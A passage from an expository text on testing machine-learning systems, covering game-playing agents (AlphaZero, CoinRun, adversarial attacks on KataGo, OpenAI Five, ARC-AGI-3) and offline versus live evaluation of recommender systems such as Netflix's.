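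1. A neural network, whose parameters θ are random at first, receives a position. It returns a probability for each move, written **p**, and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second, better-informed set of probabilities, **π**.
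3. The program picks a move according to **π** and does the same for the other side, until the rules end the game with a result z of −1, 0 or 1.
4. The program adjusts θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖². The first term brings the estimate closer to the real result, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small.
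5. The updated network plays the next games.

In this loss, z takes the place of the label, and it is always correct. The computers generate new examples as fast as they can play. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to produce games and 64 to train the network, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had used a validation step like Samuel's, in which a new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55 percent of their games. AlphaZero dropped this step and always played with its latest network.

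### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average score when a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, and E = 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91. After a game with result S, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where the constant K sets how fast ratings adjust. With K = 20, A gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

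The formula also works backwards, from a score to a difference in ratings. Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against three other programs, in matches of 100 games with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 0.64 | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 0.91 | 402 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 70 |

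A hundred games give a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Go match doesn't quite establish that AlphaZero was the stronger player. More games would settle it and would take only computer time. The conditions of play matter too, and critics objected that a fixed minute per move and a small memory had handicapped Stockfish. In the 1,000-game chess match that the team published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, which implies a lead of about 50 Elo points, half the earlier figure.

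Elo's formula assumes that one number describes a player's strength, much as the difficulty model of Recht and colleagues gives each image classifier a single skill value. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, then A should average 0.99 points per game against C, even if they have never played each other. The assumption holds well enough among players who learned the game in similar ways.

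### Games and the five conditions

Board games meet most of the five conditions for a useful test almost perfectly. The rules define success exactly, new cases are easy to generate, and a lost game harms nobody. Board games technically violate the condition that outputs should not change later cases, since every move changes the next position. But the rules also determine what each move leads to, so developers can simulate the consequences millions of times before anyone uses the program.

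Even in games, test cases may not come from the same source as the cases in use. The rules determine the legal moves, but not how the opponent plays. A score from self-play is an average over opponents that play like the program itself, and users may play quite differently. Similarly, a score on some levels of a video game may be a poor guide to performance on the others. Researchers have found serious failures both against different opponents and on new levels.

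### Agents that memorised their levels

For years, researchers tested game-playing agents (programs that choose actions) on the same levels they had trained them on. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how much worse agents do on new levels, which this practice had hidden. They wrote a simple video game, CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from one of about four billion numbers. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested each agent over 10,000 attempts at levels it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a small network and a larger one reached the coin.

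| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network scored highest on its training levels when it trained on the 100-level set, but it also scored lowest on new levels after that training. A developer who judged by training scores would have picked the wrong agent. In random mazes, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was still noticeable with 20,000 training levels.

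A sequel, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), extended the method to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers also imitated the usual way of testing on Atari games by giving agents the same levels in the same order every time. The agents got through the first several levels of most games, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the order was made random, they turned out to have learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

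Holding out whole levels is the same remedy as Bledsoe's split by writer, and it is easy when a generator makes the levels. But it only tests how an agent handles what varies between levels. The coin in CoinRun is always at the right-hand end, so testing on new levels can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that has learned only to run to the right.

### Opponents that Go programs had not met

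Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states, ought to be one of the safest places to trust a test score, because the strongest programs play far above human level and have trained on millions of games against an opponent trying to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether such programs still had weaknesses by targeting KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained a second program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than to play well. This took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

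The new program won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any human. By Elo's formula, that result alone would put it more than 600 points above KataGo. Yet human amateurs beat the new program. Because it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, no single scale of strength can fit all three results.

More computing time helped KataGo only a little. When it examined ten million continuations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. In many of these losses, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until shortly before the end. A Go expert on the team studied the winning program's games, copied its approach without a computer's help and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have since beaten several other leading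 Go programs in the same way.

KataGo's developer and two research teams tried a series of repairs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report the later ones. Each repair worked well against the opponents that had prompted it and failed against a newly trained one:

| Repair | Wins by an earlier opponent | Wins by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
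| A fixed rule against the first attack found | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% |
| Training on positions from the second attack, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games | 47% |
| More training of this kind, to December 2023 | – | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | – | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | under 5% | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The rows don't rank the repairs, because KataGo and its variants had different amounts of thinking time. The nine-round defence looks better with more thinking time. The opponent that won 81 percent of games against it won only 4 percent when the defender could examine eight times as many continuations, although another opponent still won 42 percent when that limit was much higher. Wang and colleagues think that enough training of this kind might eventually make attacks require too much computing to find. So far, attackers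 have usually needed a small fraction of the computing that the defenders used.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the fault. A program that meets only opponents of its own strength, which choose moves the way it does, is unlikely to explore positions that none of them would bring about. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the fault before. KataGo's high average score against ordinary opponents is still correct, but it doesn't measure how well the program plays against someone who searches for positions it handles badly.

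A trained attacker is more like the coin-tosser who exploited the test scores than the Kaggle contestants, whose reuse of public scores did little harm. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended uses, where an attacker can do more than choose legal moves. They infer this from one game, but Go should have been a favourable case for robustness.

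### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, learned the game through ten months of self-play. On April 13, 2019, it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The researchers then let anyone play against it from April 18 to 21, because they did not regard one such win as proof that it could cope with whatever the public might try.

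OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent, losing 42 games to 29 teams. The researchers counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins because human players often give up when they are losing, though some left for technical or personal reasons. Without these games, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0 percent, so counting them hardly affects the result.

The public matches were a better test than almost any held-out data set, because the players chose their own tactics and many presumably looked for weaknesses. But the players had four days and no copy of the system to practise against, while the program that beat KataGo trained for the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, with KataGo available throughout. The matches are therefore good evidence of how the system plays against people, but only weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined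 attacker.

OpenAI Five also played its matches in a reduced version of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded a few items, and hand-written scripts made some of its decisions, such as the order of purchases. The rules also changed during the project, because Dota 2's publisher releases new versions that alter heroes, items and maps. OpenAI moved its system to the latest version eight days before the match with Team OG. The researchers altered the system more than twenty times during the project to keep up with such updates and with their own changes. Developers of spam filters always have to deal with a changing task, unlike developers of chess programs.

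### Two accounts of how games differ from other tasks

The psychologist Robin Hogarth asked when experience gives people reliable intuitions. According to *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), he called a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. Board games are a common example of a kind environment. Hogarth's own example is weather forecasting, where the forecaster soon learns whether it rained. *Kind and Wicked* (2024) points out that kind environments can still be difficult. Go is very hard, but players can always tell whether they won.

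A wicked environment can repeatedly confirm a false belief. Hogarth describes a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for predicting typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and many of the patients then fell ill. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease, yet he would have scored very well on a test set made from his records.

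In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) quotes the abstract of a later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues. The paper divides inference into two settings, one where people acquire information and one where they apply it. An environment is kind when the two settings match closely. Asking whether an environment is kind is nearly the same as asking whether training and deployment data come from the same distribution. The distinction between the two settings also explains how a program can fail in a game as kind as Go. KataGo received accurate feedback on every game it played in training, but those games did not match the ones its attackers played.

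Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors approached the difference as engineers. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside research. Dota 2 has versions of four of them:

- very large numbers of possible inputs and actions
- information that the system can't see
- decisions that have to be made in real time
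- long delays before an action has its effect

OpenAI Five's success suggests that enough computing can overcome these four, at least in a simulated game. The other five are different in kind:

- developers may have only recorded data from whatever system was in use before
- they can try out few actions on the real system
- some mistakes must never, or hardly ever, happen
- nobody has fully specified the goal, or several goals conflict
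- the people in charge want to understand why the system acts as it does

More computing power doesn't remove these five obstacles, because they come from the lack of a complete set of rules. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can work out the result of any legal move. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that many real systems have no simulator and that building one can be extremely difficult. A company that runs a cooling plant has to learn from the plant itself, where a bad experiment costs money or breaks something. In a follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues defined each challenge mathematically and measured its effect on leading methods. They used a suite of simulated control tasks, which makes the measurements repeatable, but the lack of a simulator is the one difficulty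 they could not reproduce this way.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

A game system usually trains on the game it will play. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general reasoning, tried to remove this advantage. Its test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small puzzle games that its own studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim. Each game has at least six levels. People with no preparation can solve all the games, usually within minutes. In March 2026 the best AI models scored under 1 percent.

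That score measures efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula, in which each level's weight is its number. For each level it completes, an agent earns the level's weight times (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. The factor (h/a)² is capped at 1.15 to limit the credit for beating the human baseline, and the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent.

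The foundation's two earlier tests used still puzzles. It kept the official test puzzles private, but they resembled the public ones, so developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code or named the test. The foundation concluded that private test cases should differ in kind from the public examples. The condition that test cases come from the same source as the cases in use suits a postal service, which wants a reader for the handwriting it will receive. The foundation wants to measure how well a system handles something new, and a test set too much like the training data can't measure that.

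ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use to score companies' models, and 55 private games for a competition. Researchers can experiment freely only on the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on these, but warns that two of the models it used were released after the games and may have been trained on them.

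Scores on the semi-private games rose within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent. It did so on the adapted setup, and scored 70.3 percent on the standard one.

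The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had argued for these features in July, after an earlier model did surprisingly badly without them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, compared with under 1 percent for March's best models, and the adapted setup added another 37 points. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore overstates the role of the harness, the software around the model. A customer who will use OpenAI's own tools should look at the score with those tools, while someone comparing companies needs a setup that treats them alike.

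Sampling error also remains. Even if 55 games were drawn independently from all the games the studio might invent, a system that succeeded at every one could still fail on about 5 percent of new ones.

### From new games to work

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't tell the player the rules, which AlphaZero knew from the start, but it keeps most of AlphaZero's other advantages. Nothing changes while the player thinks, nearly everything that matters is on the screen, some games have an undo button, and failure only uses up actions. Most importantly, the designers know the aim even if the player doesn't, and a program checks exactly whether the player has achieved it.

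There is also some doubt about which ability the early scores measured. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as possible to the originals, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The translation was imperfect because some of the puzzles are essentially spatial, but the result suggests that models had trouble seeing the grid as well as discovering the rules. A low score therefore did not prove that a model couldn't work out an unfamiliar system, and part of the later rise in scores may reflect better handling of grids.

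GPT-6 Astra's other results allow a rough comparison with office tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on a computer. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low ARC-AGI-3 scores had puzzled OpenAI, already had 65.7 percent on OSWorld 2.0. The newer model was better on both tests, but its improvement was much smaller on OSWorld 2.0. On paid freelance projects, GPT-6 Astra matched a human professional only about a fifth of the time.

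When the model came out, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, called the ARC result impressive but predicted many problems with open-ended tasks and the best performance where answers can be checked (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The foundation similarly argues in its own paper that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and the field supplies exact feedback on what is correct. Games supply that feedback by definition, and computer programs often do because they either pass or fail their tests, but a reply to an angry customer has no such result for a program to check.

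## Recommender systems: recorded ratings against live users

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue of films, products or news stories. No rules like those of chess determine whether a pick was right, but developers have two kinds of evidence. In offline evaluation, they hold back some records of what users rated, watched or bought, and score the system on them. They can also run an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to different versions of the system and compares the results. A live test can take months, so developers would like the offline score to predict its outcome, but it often doesn't.

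### The Netflix Prize

On October 2, 2006, Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, released about 100 million film ratings. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict its customers' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. More than 50,000 people took part.

Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, describe the data. Between October 1998 and December 2005, 480,189 customers had given one to five stars to some of 17,770 films. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have 8.5 billion cells, of which 98.8 percent were empty. Almost half the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while the least-rated film had three ratings. Netflix divided the ratings into four sets:

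| Set | Ratings | What contestants saw | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99,072,112 | every rating | fitting models |
| Probe | 1,408,395 | every rating | validation |
| Quiz | 1,408,342 | their overall score | public leaderboard |
| Test | 1,408,789 | nothing | deciding the prize |

Netflix randomly split one pool of ratings into the probe, quiz and test sets. It drew the pool from its most recent ratings because it cared more about predicting future ratings than about explaining old ones. The ratings in the pool were also spread much more evenly across customers than those in the training set. Contestants submitted predictions for the quiz and test sets together, without knowing which cases belonged to which.

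The score was the root mean squared error, or RMSE. If r is a customer's real rating and r̂ the prediction, then over n ratings

RMSE = √( (1/n) · [(r̂₁ − r₁)² + … + (r̂ₙ − rₙ)²] ).

Squaring gives large mistakes extra weight. Errors of ½, ½ and 2 stars average one star, but their RMSE is 1.22.

The simplest method predicts each film's average rating. Its RMSE was 1.0104 on the training set and 1.0528 on the probe set, a gap of 0.042, which is almost half the size of the improvement that won the prize. Nearly all of this gap must come from distribution shift, because the probe ratings have later dates and a different mix of customers. Overfitting can explain little of it, since the method fits only 17,770 averages to 99 million ratings, and sampling error on 1.4 million ratings is only about 0.001.

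Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the test set, so the target was 0.8572. On July 26, 2009, a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 percent. Twenty minutes later, a rival team matched that score to four decimal places, the precision used under the rules, and lost because it had submitted later.

As in the Kaggle contests, reusing the public quiz score for three years seems to have done little harm. The Netflix Prize winners' error was 0.0013 higher on the test set than on the quiz set, but Cinematch's was also 0.0011 higher, so most of the gap arose because the test cases were slightly harder.

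### Why Netflix left the winning entry unused

Netflix never put the winning entry into service, for reasons given in its blog post, Amatriain and Basilico's *Netflix Recommendations* (2012), which Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won* quotes at length. A year into the contest, the leading team had improved on Cinematch by 8.43 percent with a blend of 107 algorithms. Netflix adopted the best two. One was matrix factorisation, which gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network. Their errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 in a simple blend, which gave about three-quarters of the improvement that later won the prize.

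Even these two methods needed work, because the contest versions were built to handle 100 million ratings when Netflix had more than 5 billion, and couldn't take in new ratings as members added them. Netflix tested some of the later methods offline and decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort".

The task also changed after Netflix began streaming in 2007, a year after the contest started. DVD customers were choosing for a future evening, and they chose carefully because an exchange took more than a day. Streaming customers want something to watch now, and they can try several videos and abandon them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a star rating had been the main sign that a DVD customer had watched a film. With streaming, the company could see what people played, when, and how far they got. It eventually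 replaced the stars with thumbs up and thumbs down, as Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* announced.

Even in Netflix's DVD years, RMSE was only a rough measure of how good its recommendations were. Predicting two stars for a film the customer would give one star adds as much error as predicting four for a film they would give five, although Netflix would recommend only the second film. The contest measured rating prediction very precisely, but predicting ratings more accurately was only part of making better recommendations.

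### Records of what people were shown

People mostly watch films they expect to like, so a horror film's ratings come largely from horror fans. A model can predict those ratings well and still be badly wrong about everyone else. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, who worked on Netflix's system, call this selection the crucial difference from fields that assume data are missing at random (*Deep learning for recommender systems*, 2021). A missing rating may also mean either that the user dislikes the film or that they have never come across it.

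The recommender also adds bias, because users mostly choose from what it shows them. Suppose two films are equally appealing, and 10 percent of the people who are shown either one play it. If the service shows film A to 900 people and film B to 100, it records 90 plays of A and 10 of B. A model trained on these counts will favour A. If it then shows A to 990 people and B to 10, the service records 99 plays of A and one of B. On held-back plays, the rule "recommend A" has improved from 90 to 99 percent correct, although A is no better than B and the recommendations have become narrower. Steck and colleagues call this a feedback loop and say that breaking or at least damping it is a key challenge.

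Offline evaluation also assumes that members would have played the same videos whichever algorithm made the recommendations. A new algorithm that suggests very different videos will therefore match few recorded plays, even if members would have loved its suggestions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt advise considering how much the new algorithm differs from the one in use when interpreting its offline score, but they know of no measure of that difference that makes the scores more reliable.

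The target distribution P consists of the pairs of users and items that the new system would put on screen, so every new system has its own P. The records come from the old system's P.

### Splits that let a model learn from the future

A developer can avoid one source of error entirely by choosing the right way to split recorded interactions. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares the common splits. The shares in the table come from an earlier survey it cites, which covered 85 papers from leading conferences between 2017 and 2019.

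| Split | Test set | Share of papers | Later data in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random sample of interactions or users | 53.7% | yes |
| Leave-one-out | each user's last interaction | 28% | yes |
| By date | everything after a fixed date | 12.3% | no |

Leave-one-out can let a model train on data from the future. It predicts each user's next step from that user's past, but recommenders also learn from other users. If Anna's last purchase was in 2020 and Carl was still shopping in 2021, the model can use Carl's 2021 purchases to predict Anna's last one. It may even recommend Anna a phone that did not exist when she was shopping.

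To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues used ten years of data from each of four collections: MovieLens film ratings, Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of music and of electronics. They tested four well-known models on users whose last interaction fell in year five. They first trained the models on data up to the end of that year, then extended the training data one year at a time.

All four models began to recommend items that had not yet appeared. With all ten years of data, these made up about a fifth of the electronics recommended by NeuMF, a neural network. On MovieLens, the share was at most 2 percent for every model. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. NeuMF's hit rate, the share of cases in which the item the user chose was among its top 20 recommendations, rose by 40 to 66 percent on Amazon music, depending on how many later years the training data included. On electronics,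 it ranged from 38 percent lower to 14 percent higher.

The ranking of the four models also changed with the amount of future data, which matters more than the errors in the scores. Leakage helps some recommenders and hurts others, so unlike a hard MNIST digit, it doesn't cancel out when models are compared.

Another leak can come from the order of rows in a file. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, found that 27 percent of the ratings in a version of MovieLens share a timestamp with another rating by the same user. The file lists such ratings by film number, so two users who rated the same films in different orders appear to have rated them in the same order. When Hidasi and Czapp removed the part of a model that learns from order, its accuracy fell by about a quarter, because the model had been learning how the file was sorted.

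They also criticise a common scoring shortcut. To save computation, many researchers rank the right item against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. An item that the model ranks 1,490th out of 10,000, which a user of the real service would never see, then has a better than 90 percent chance of making the top 20.

### Reweighting the records

If developers know how likely each rating was to enter the records, they can correct for the selection. Suppose 1,000 users could each rate a thriller and a documentary, which makes 2,000 pairs. The service promotes the thriller, so 80 percent of users rate it, but only 10 percent rate the documentary. A model's average squared error is 0.5 on the thriller and 2.0 on the documentary, so its true average over all pairs is 1.25. The records contain 800 thriller ratings and 100 documentary ratings, and their plain average is

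(800 × 0.5 + 100 × 2.0) / 900 ≈ 0.67,

about half the true figure. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each recorded error by its propensity, the probability that the pair would enter the records, and then divides the total by the number of all pairs:

(800 × 0.5/0.8 + 100 × 2.0/0.1) / 2,000 = (500 + 2,000) / 2,000 = 1.25.

Each documentary rating now stands for ten users, and the estimate is right.

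The estimate quickly becomes less reliable as propensities fall. If only one user in 1,000 rates the documentary, the records will contain one such rating on average, with a weight of 1,000. There is a 37 percent chance that they contain none, in which case the estimate is 0.25, while with two ratings it is 2.25. If the service never shows the documentary, no weight can make up for the missing ratings.

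Developers also have to know the propensities. If they assume a propensity of 20 percent for the documentary when it is really 10 percent, the estimate falls to 0.75. The method also assumes that the users who rated the documentary resemble those who didn't, which is doubtful if people mainly rate what they enjoyed. Using a separate propensity for each kind of user would help, but developers would have to estimate all of them. Hidasi and Czapp judge that such corrections still do not scale to the huge number of choices a real recommender has. Steck and colleagues say that similar weighting has proved less effective in training powerful neural networks.

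Developers can instead create the propensities themselves. Netflix adds some randomness to its recommendations and records the probability of each one it shows. Members occasionally get a slightly worse suggestion, but in Netflix's live tests the initial harm was too small to distinguish from noise. The company also trains its recommender on videos that members found through search, since these depend less on what it had recommended. However, randomising recommendations is itself a form of live experiment, so only those who run the service can do it.

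### How A/B tests took over

For companies with enough users, the A/B test became the main basis for decisions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe Netflix's procedure as of 2015:

1. Engineers train many versions of an algorithm, say on data up to two days ago. Each version ranks the catalogue, and the engineers check how highly it placed the videos that members played in the last two days.
2. They pick the most promising versions, typically 5 to 10, for a live test.
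3. The company assigns members at random to one of these versions or to the current one, and each member keeps the same version for two to six months.
4. Analysts compare how much the groups watched and how many members kept their subscriptions.

Developers now use the offline score only to choose which versions to test on live users. Randomly assigning users to versions removes selection bias, because the groups differ only by chance and each version is judged by how users respond to its own recommendations.

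Live tests need very large samples. If half the members in a test keep their subscriptions, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points in this retention rate requires about two million members per group. Some gains are still due to chance. Retention sometimes rises in one group even though its members watch no more than the others. Netflix then repeats the test, and the gain usually disappears. Existing members may also react to the change itself, for instance because a new algorithm shows them titles they had never noticed, so Netflix prefers to test on new members, although there are fewer of them.

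Live test results can contradict expert judgement. Netflix compared two lists of shows similar to *House of Cards*. The list that included the original British version looked more relevant to most people, but the list that leaned towards popular titles did better in the live test.

### How well offline scores predict live results

Netflix's engineers have twice reported that offline scores are a weak guide to live results. In 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the company relied heavily on these scores "for lack of a better option", but that the scores did not predict A/B results as well as the company would like. In 2021, Steck and colleagues reported that large offline gains from deep learning models sometimes vanished in live tests and, in rare cases, turned into losses. They suggest that a more powerful model exploits any flaw in the offline measure more thoroughly. Netflix eventually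 got large improvements from deep learning both offline and live, but only after several rounds of changing the measures along with the models.

A better offline measure can help. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a live experiment at the German online retailer OTTO over two weeks in 2024. They trained one model that could give more weight either to clicks or to orders, and served it to five groups of users, each with a different setting, for a total of 26.5 million impressions. Their main offline measure was recall at 20, the share of cases in which the item the user clicked next was among the model's top 20. A setting with 1 percent higher recall got about 0.9 percent more clicks per impression, but 0.2 percent fewer purchases per click. A second measure estimated how often clicked items led to orders, and multiplying it by recall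 predicted units sold.

This is good evidence that offline scores can guide small adjustments at one shop. But all five groups used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether offline scores are reliable for choosing the better of two different models, which is what researchers usually need them for.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) come closer to answering that question in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They used judgements from 51 active MovieLens users, who had said how much they wanted to see each of many films suggested by various algorithms. The users had not chosen to rate these films, so the judgements suffer less from selection bias. The researchers ranked 97 model configurations twice, first by how well they predicted the judgements and then by an ordinary test on held-back ratings, split by date to prevent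 leakage.

Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of models from an ordinary test agrees with the ranking from users' judgements. It is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For films that users were very interested in seeing, the ordinary test that agreed best with users' judgements had a τ of 0.29 when only each model's top 10 suggestions counted and 0.43 when the top 100 did. A τ of 0.43 means that the two methods agree on which of two models is better about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two models that did best on users' judgements ranked no higher than 22nd and 23rd on any ordinary test.

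Model rankings carried over far better from ImageNet to ImageNot, but many of the 97 recommender configurations were close variants, which are harder to rank than landmark designs. The judgements also came from only 51 people, and people don't always enjoy the films they want to see. Even so, the study weakens the idea that rankings carry over when scores don't, because the choice of recorded ratings favours some recommenders over others.

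*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, describes live tests as largely unavailable to academics and offline evaluation as the dominant method in research. Companies' live results also have a scientific weakness. Hidasi and Czapp point out that nobody outside the company can check or repeat them.

### What clicks and subscriptions leave out

An A/B test compares versions fairly on whatever the company measures. Netflix wants to maximise its members' long-term satisfaction, which it can't observe. It argues that retention is a good substitute, since its revenue comes from subscriptions and members can easily cancel. But retention changes slowly, and many of the members who leave do so because a payment failed, which has little to do with the recommendations. Netflix therefore also measures viewing time, which is strongly correlated with retention.

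Each substitute measure can mislead in a different way. Counting hours favours a 60-hour series over a two-hour film, even if the film gave more pleasure, while counting different titles favours films. A shorter search before the first play may mean that the suggestions were better, or that the screen gave members too little information to reject a poor choice. Members who like the service may recommend it to friends, but the comparison does not count those friends because they are outside the test groups.

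Retention is an imperfect sign of value. A member may keep paying out of habit, or because others in the household watch. This is a problem of construct validity, which a larger A/B test doesn't solve.

### Nickel's theorem

In *No free delivery service*, Nickel (2024) argues mathematically that, under certain assumptions, no analysis of the recorded ratings can replace a test on live users.

1. Imagine the full table of ratings, with a row for each user, a column for each item, and in each cell the rating that the user would give.
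2. Assume that the table has rank at most k. This means that k numbers for each user and k for each item, combined as in matrix factorisation, are enough to produce every cell. A higher k allows more complicated tastes.
3. Call any table of rank at most k that agrees with all the recorded ratings a possible world. The records can't tell us which possible world is the real one.
4. Draw the records as a graph, with a dot for each user and each item and a line for each recorded rating. Nickel calls this the sample graph.
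5. Delete every dot with fewer than k lines, along with its lines. This may leave other dots with too few lines, so repeat until no more dots disappear. What remains is the k-core.
6. If any user or item lies outside the k-core, infinitely many possible worlds fit the records.

For example, suppose k is 5 and a user has rated three films. Even if we knew the five numbers for every film, we would have only three equations for the user's five unknown numbers. Infinitely many solutions fit, and they give different predictions for the films the user hasn't rated.

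Nickel then adds three assumptions. All possible worlds are equally likely, ratings can take any value, and the aim is a low average error over all pairs of users and items, each counting equally. Let R be a model's true risk on that target and θ any estimate of it from the records. If the sample graph has dots outside the k-core, then for every margin ε

Pr(|θ − R| ≤ ε) = 0.

This is because the possible worlds form a space that extends without limit in at least one direction. The worlds in which a given model has a small error occupy a bounded region of that space, and the region's share approaches zero as one considers more of the space. The result applies to inverse-propensity weighting too, since θ can be any estimate.

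In social data, a few users and items usually have very many records and most have few. Nickel models this with a power law, in which the share of users with at least k ratings falls in proportion to k^(−α). The Book Crossing dataset of book ratings roughly fits α = 2.38, with a minimum of 8 ratings per user. With these values, the share of users with enough ratings is 100 percent at rank 8, 58.8 percent at rank 10, 11.3 percent at rank 20 and 0.2 percent at rank 100. These are upper limits on the share of users with a valid test, because having enough ratings is necessary for a valid test but doesn't guarantee one.

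### One hundred versions of MovieLens

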